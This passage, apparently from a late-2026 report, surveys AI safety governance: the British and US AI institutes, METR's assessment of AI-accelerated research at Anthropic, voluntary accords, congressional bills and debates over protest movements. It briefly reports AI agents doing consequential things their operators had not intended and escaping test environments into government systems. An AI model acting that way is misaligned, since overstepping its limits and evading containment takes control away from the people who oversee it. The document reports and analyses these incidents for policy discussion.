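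This took less than eight months from the first letter, compared with the 18 years between Alvarez's paper on the dinosaurs and NASA's first target for finding asteroids. The letters probably weren't the only reason. Ministers could try ChatGPT for themselves, and they would have wanted a policy on it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, chaired by Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 countries nominate advisers to the report, which summarises evidence but does not recommend policy. Unlike the ozone assessments, it is not part of a treaty process, so a government can endorse it without acting on it.

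### Two institutes compared

Both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

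The table compares the two in December 2026 on the five parts of competence.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research and testing, without legal powers over companies | Testing and standards, without a law of its own |
| Money | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | $10 million a year |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff by 2025 | No permanent head since July |
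| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, on terms the government has not published |
| Independence | Part of a ministry, but publishes warnings | Informally reports to the White House and has stopped publishing |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) reports the extra British money.

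The American institute's trouble is mostly political. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the parent agency has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the institute no longer published its test results. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes an October plan to put three of its senior officials under two White House advisers. Some people think this could bring the institute more money and attention. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders cannot tell which is happening while the institute isn't publishing its results.

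A House committee approved a bill in June to write the institute into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give the institute two of the usual signs of established research, but the nanotechnology programme had both and still faced a proposal to cut its safety work by two-thirds.

Britain's institute is in much better shape. It has hired technical staff from the leading laboratories and is willing to alarm its own government. But companies can refuse to let it examine their models, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any statutory power to examine a model, of independent checks on companies'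 safety claims, and of a power to stop a dangerous system. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

Those terms are often close. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The government is also setting up a separate laboratory to study biological threats, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, but a laboratory that plans its work around them would struggle without them.

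In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about several cases over the summer in which AI agents, left alone with a task for hours or days, did consequential things their operators had not intended. OpenAI and Anthropic reported some of these cases, and the institute reported one from its own testing. The institute deserves credit for disclosing it, but even the government's specialists could not fully control the systems they were testing.

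### What METR could publish

METR is an American research organisation that tests AI models and does not belong to any government or AI developer. In 2026 it examined how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the company's research. The worry is that such use could lead to Good's intelligence explosion, which people in the field now call recursive self-improvement.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

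METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which would mean that without AI's contribution the models would be improving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

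Readers cannot check much of this because the agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

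Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit, since publishing the evidence could make the problem worse if it explains how to do AI research twice as fast. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and the public couldn't tell the difference from the redacted text.

METR remained willing to criticize Anthropic under the arrangement. In May METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold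 for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models.

So METR's judgement looks fairly independent, but its access depends on Anthropic, which could decline to invite it next year. When evidence is missing, readers tend to fill the gap with their own assumptions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from the assessment that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Someone who started from the low end of METR's range could reach a much less alarming conclusion.

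A government evaluator with a legal right of access could read the unredacted version without publishing it. Neither Britain nor the United States has given its institute that right.

### The accord, the testing framework and the bills

After the summer's incidents, Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing". They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. On 3 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

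The companies will therefore choose their auditors, and presumably pay them, a month before anyone has to specify what the auditors should check. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the standards for financial audits and punishes false accounts. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the accord.

An executive order in June proposed another arrangement that the government calls voluntary, in which companies give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request. The legal publication Lawfare called this a de facto licensing system. The Information reported that, as of early November,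 the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

The United States has shown that it can stop a model, which Britain cannot do, but it has not shown that it knows when to stop one. Companies cannot prepare for a test whose contents are secret, and voters cannot tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous or because they were quarrelling with its maker.

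Three proposals in Congress would put some of this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article from December 2026, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
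- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these proposals is law. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator would struggle to meet that standard if the developer held the best evidence.

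### Will institutions be ready in time?

Some people find the growth of these institutions reassuring. They think governments were ignorant of AI risk because there was little to see, and will learn as evidence arrives. In their view, campaigners have already put the subject on the agenda and can leave it to the professionals.

In a 2013 LessWrong post, Muehlhauser examined an early form of this argument, asking whether the world's elites would manage the creation of AI well without special efforts by people like his colleagues at MIRI. He laid out a case for hope that he did not endorse: visible signs will probably precede powerful AI, leaders who see them will probably take safety measures, and those measures will probably be enough. He mentioned the response to asteroids as an encouraging precedent. In a later post he said his own answer to the question was probably no.

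The argument works only if all three steps hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent (0.8³). Those odds are little comfort if the alternative is a catastrophe, but they are far better than many people at MIRI would give.

There is now evidence of the risk, whereas in 2013 one could reasonably have feared that there would be no warning at all. Narayan told Parliament that, in the institute's tests, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above the trend. The Commons committee wrote that AI agents had escaped from test environments and got into government systems. The harder problem in 2026 is that much of the best evidence belongs to companies, and METR thought that a lot of what it saw there could plausibly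 be interpreted in several ways.

On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell, who run Britain's AI Security Institute, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham, prime minister since July, read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI and four principles for an international agreement, including independent checks on developers. He asked the companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it.

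Trump had seen reports of the same incidents. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) recounts that in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". But he also got companies to sign the accord, so the evidence had some effect on him. Still, if two governments can draw such different conclusions from similar facts, more facts may not bring them to agree.

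The last step is the weakest. The institute conceded in its letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Lawmaking is also slow compared with the technology. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about twelvefold in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect (2^(18/5) ≈ 12). Task length is only a rough guide to danger, but a regulator would be enforcing rules Congress wrote for much weaker models.

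Even if all three steps held, they would not show that campaigners should stand down. Governments became interested in AI partly because people wrote letters, lobbied ministers and offered to staff the institutes. Most of these people were insiders, and the AI Security Institute was created without public marches, which is the best argument for leaving the work to professionals. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the inside approach with that institute, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and with parts of the European Union's AI Act. It also notes that these gains were fragile. Trump rescinded the order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its act. Few voters had asked for either measure, so politicians could reverse them with little political risk.

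### MIRI's return to the public

In January 2024 MIRI reversed its 2013 decision to leave most outreach to the universities. Its leaders no longer expected technical research to succeed in time, so they put policy first, communication second and research third. They wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Soares toured to promote it and spoke at a street protest in March 2026. He and Yudkowsky also met Senator Bernie Sanders, who is better known for criticizing billionaires.

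In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the signatories were less specialised than those of the institute's earlier letters and included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Prince Harry. The request was also much more demanding than those in the earlier letters, which had asked for more research in 2015 and a six-month pause in 2023.

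### The protest groups

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and has branches in several countries. It wants an international pause and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco area, has gone further by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. In September 2025 a few people in San Francisco, London and India went on hunger strike to protest the development of superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that a short PauseAI protest had frustrated him and that putting pressure on a company means "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

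The protests are still small. Trazzi organised a march to Anthropic's office and others in San Francisco in March 2026, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. One demand was that company heads promise to pause if all the others did too. This is a sensible answer to the companies' complaint that stopping alone would be pointless, but it doesn't work well as a chant. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI in the United States, has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

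The industry's political organisations have far more money. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by investors and AI executives, started in August 2025 to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who don't. It has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, which is 14 times what the American government spends on CAISI in a year.

### What the polls measure

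Many people in the United States and Britain are uneasy about AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that laws and regulation would make 72 per cent of the British public more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. In a 2026 NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

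None of these figures measures salience, because a person can dislike AI and still vote based on food prices. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, but this was his impression, not a poll result.

In a 2025 poll by Seismic, a group that studies public opinion on AI, extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group, behind jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. Campaigners prefer to cite a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or ever. The two results are compatible, because few people will tell a pollster that they want something built before it is safe, and they give nothing up by agreeing that it should wait. Respondents to the Seismic poll had to weigh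 extinction against other worries, which is closer to what a politician needs to know.

### For and against a mass movement

Social Change Lab, which ran the survey about Just Stop Oil, has argued that AI is a good subject for a social movement because it is developing quickly and unpredictably and touches so many parts of life. Cathy Rogers, one of its consultants, thinks the climate movement benefited from having some groups that shifted public opinion and others that pressed for specific changes. She gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads. The public disliked its tactics and the group declared that it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with bringing home insulation attention that more moderate groups could use. But climate groups all wanted less warming, and Rogers isn't sure that screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people who fear superintelligence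 could agree on a common aim.

Felix de Simone, one of PauseAI's American staff, says that climate campaigners learned long ago not to let an industry set the narrative, while some AI safety people still sort the companies into good and bad ones. His argument has some weight, because METR and the British institute depend on the companies' goodwill, whereas an organisation that needs nothing from Anthropic can criticise it freely.

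The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague public support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could ruin both. His first fear is that other causes would capture the movement, because the people who would fill the streets care about jobs, children and data centres. Their demands would crowd out catastrophic risks and might produce bad policy. A former climate activist who now works on AI safety told Transformer something similar, giving the example that the two sides could not even agree on the facts about data centres' water use.

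Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever turns out in large numbers will shape the result. Bills may leave out the concerns of people who refuse to mix them with other causes. So far, Leicht has less to fear from the leading bills than he expected, since all three deal with testing and blocking the most advanced models. But insiders may have influenced that focus more than the public did, and a larger movement might still change it.

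Leicht's second fear is that respectable organisations will share the blame for what he calls "perceived crackpot protesters". In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by someone in Stop AI. On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public forum over the previous two years. PauseAI "unequivocally" condemned the attack. In an earlier case, the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as head of public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording.

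Leicht is clearly right that such people exist, but staying small may not keep them away, because the attack came when the whole movement was still very small. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate campaigning did not bring comparable violence against oil executives. One attack is not enough to decide between these views. PauseAI distanced itself from the attacker, as the research on radical flanks would suggest, though that research did not cover attempted arson.

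Neither side had predicted the public reaction. AI safety people condemned the attack, while many social media users cheered it, apparently out of dislike of rich executives rather than fear of extinction. Leicht had worried that extremists would make the cause unpopular, but the cause's own members seemed more shocked by the attack than onlookers were.

### Soares on shame

Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that the field's caution has itself done harm. He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, and are more likely to take extinction seriously if a speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat rather than a shameful belief. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest claim the other guests would make was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everybody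 out, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. One of its drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He argues that politicians who believed everyone might die would demand more than paperwork, and that listeners can sense the mismatch. He admits that each of them took the veto as confirming his own view, so it could not settle which of them was right.

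He cites praise for his book as better evidence. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly and one with qualifications. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so in public. Readers who agree to endorse a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are also a self-selected group. The drafter of SB 1047 was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have in 2023.

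Some people who replied to Soares partly agreed with him. One thought people should speak without shame, but only for the position they actually hold, which might be that the threat is real and neglected rather than that everyone will die. Another warned against acting as if a contested belief were obvious, since listeners may feel the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares answered that he was not asking anyone to pretend and wanted people to name the danger they really see.

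The message experiments, in which messages about extinction did badly, do not refute Soares's claim. They varied the subject of the message, while he is talking about the speaker's manner, mostly in conversation with officials. Researchers could test this by having the same person make the same case to legislative staff, plainly to half of them and apologetically to the rest, and asking them a week later what they remembered and whether they had told their boss.
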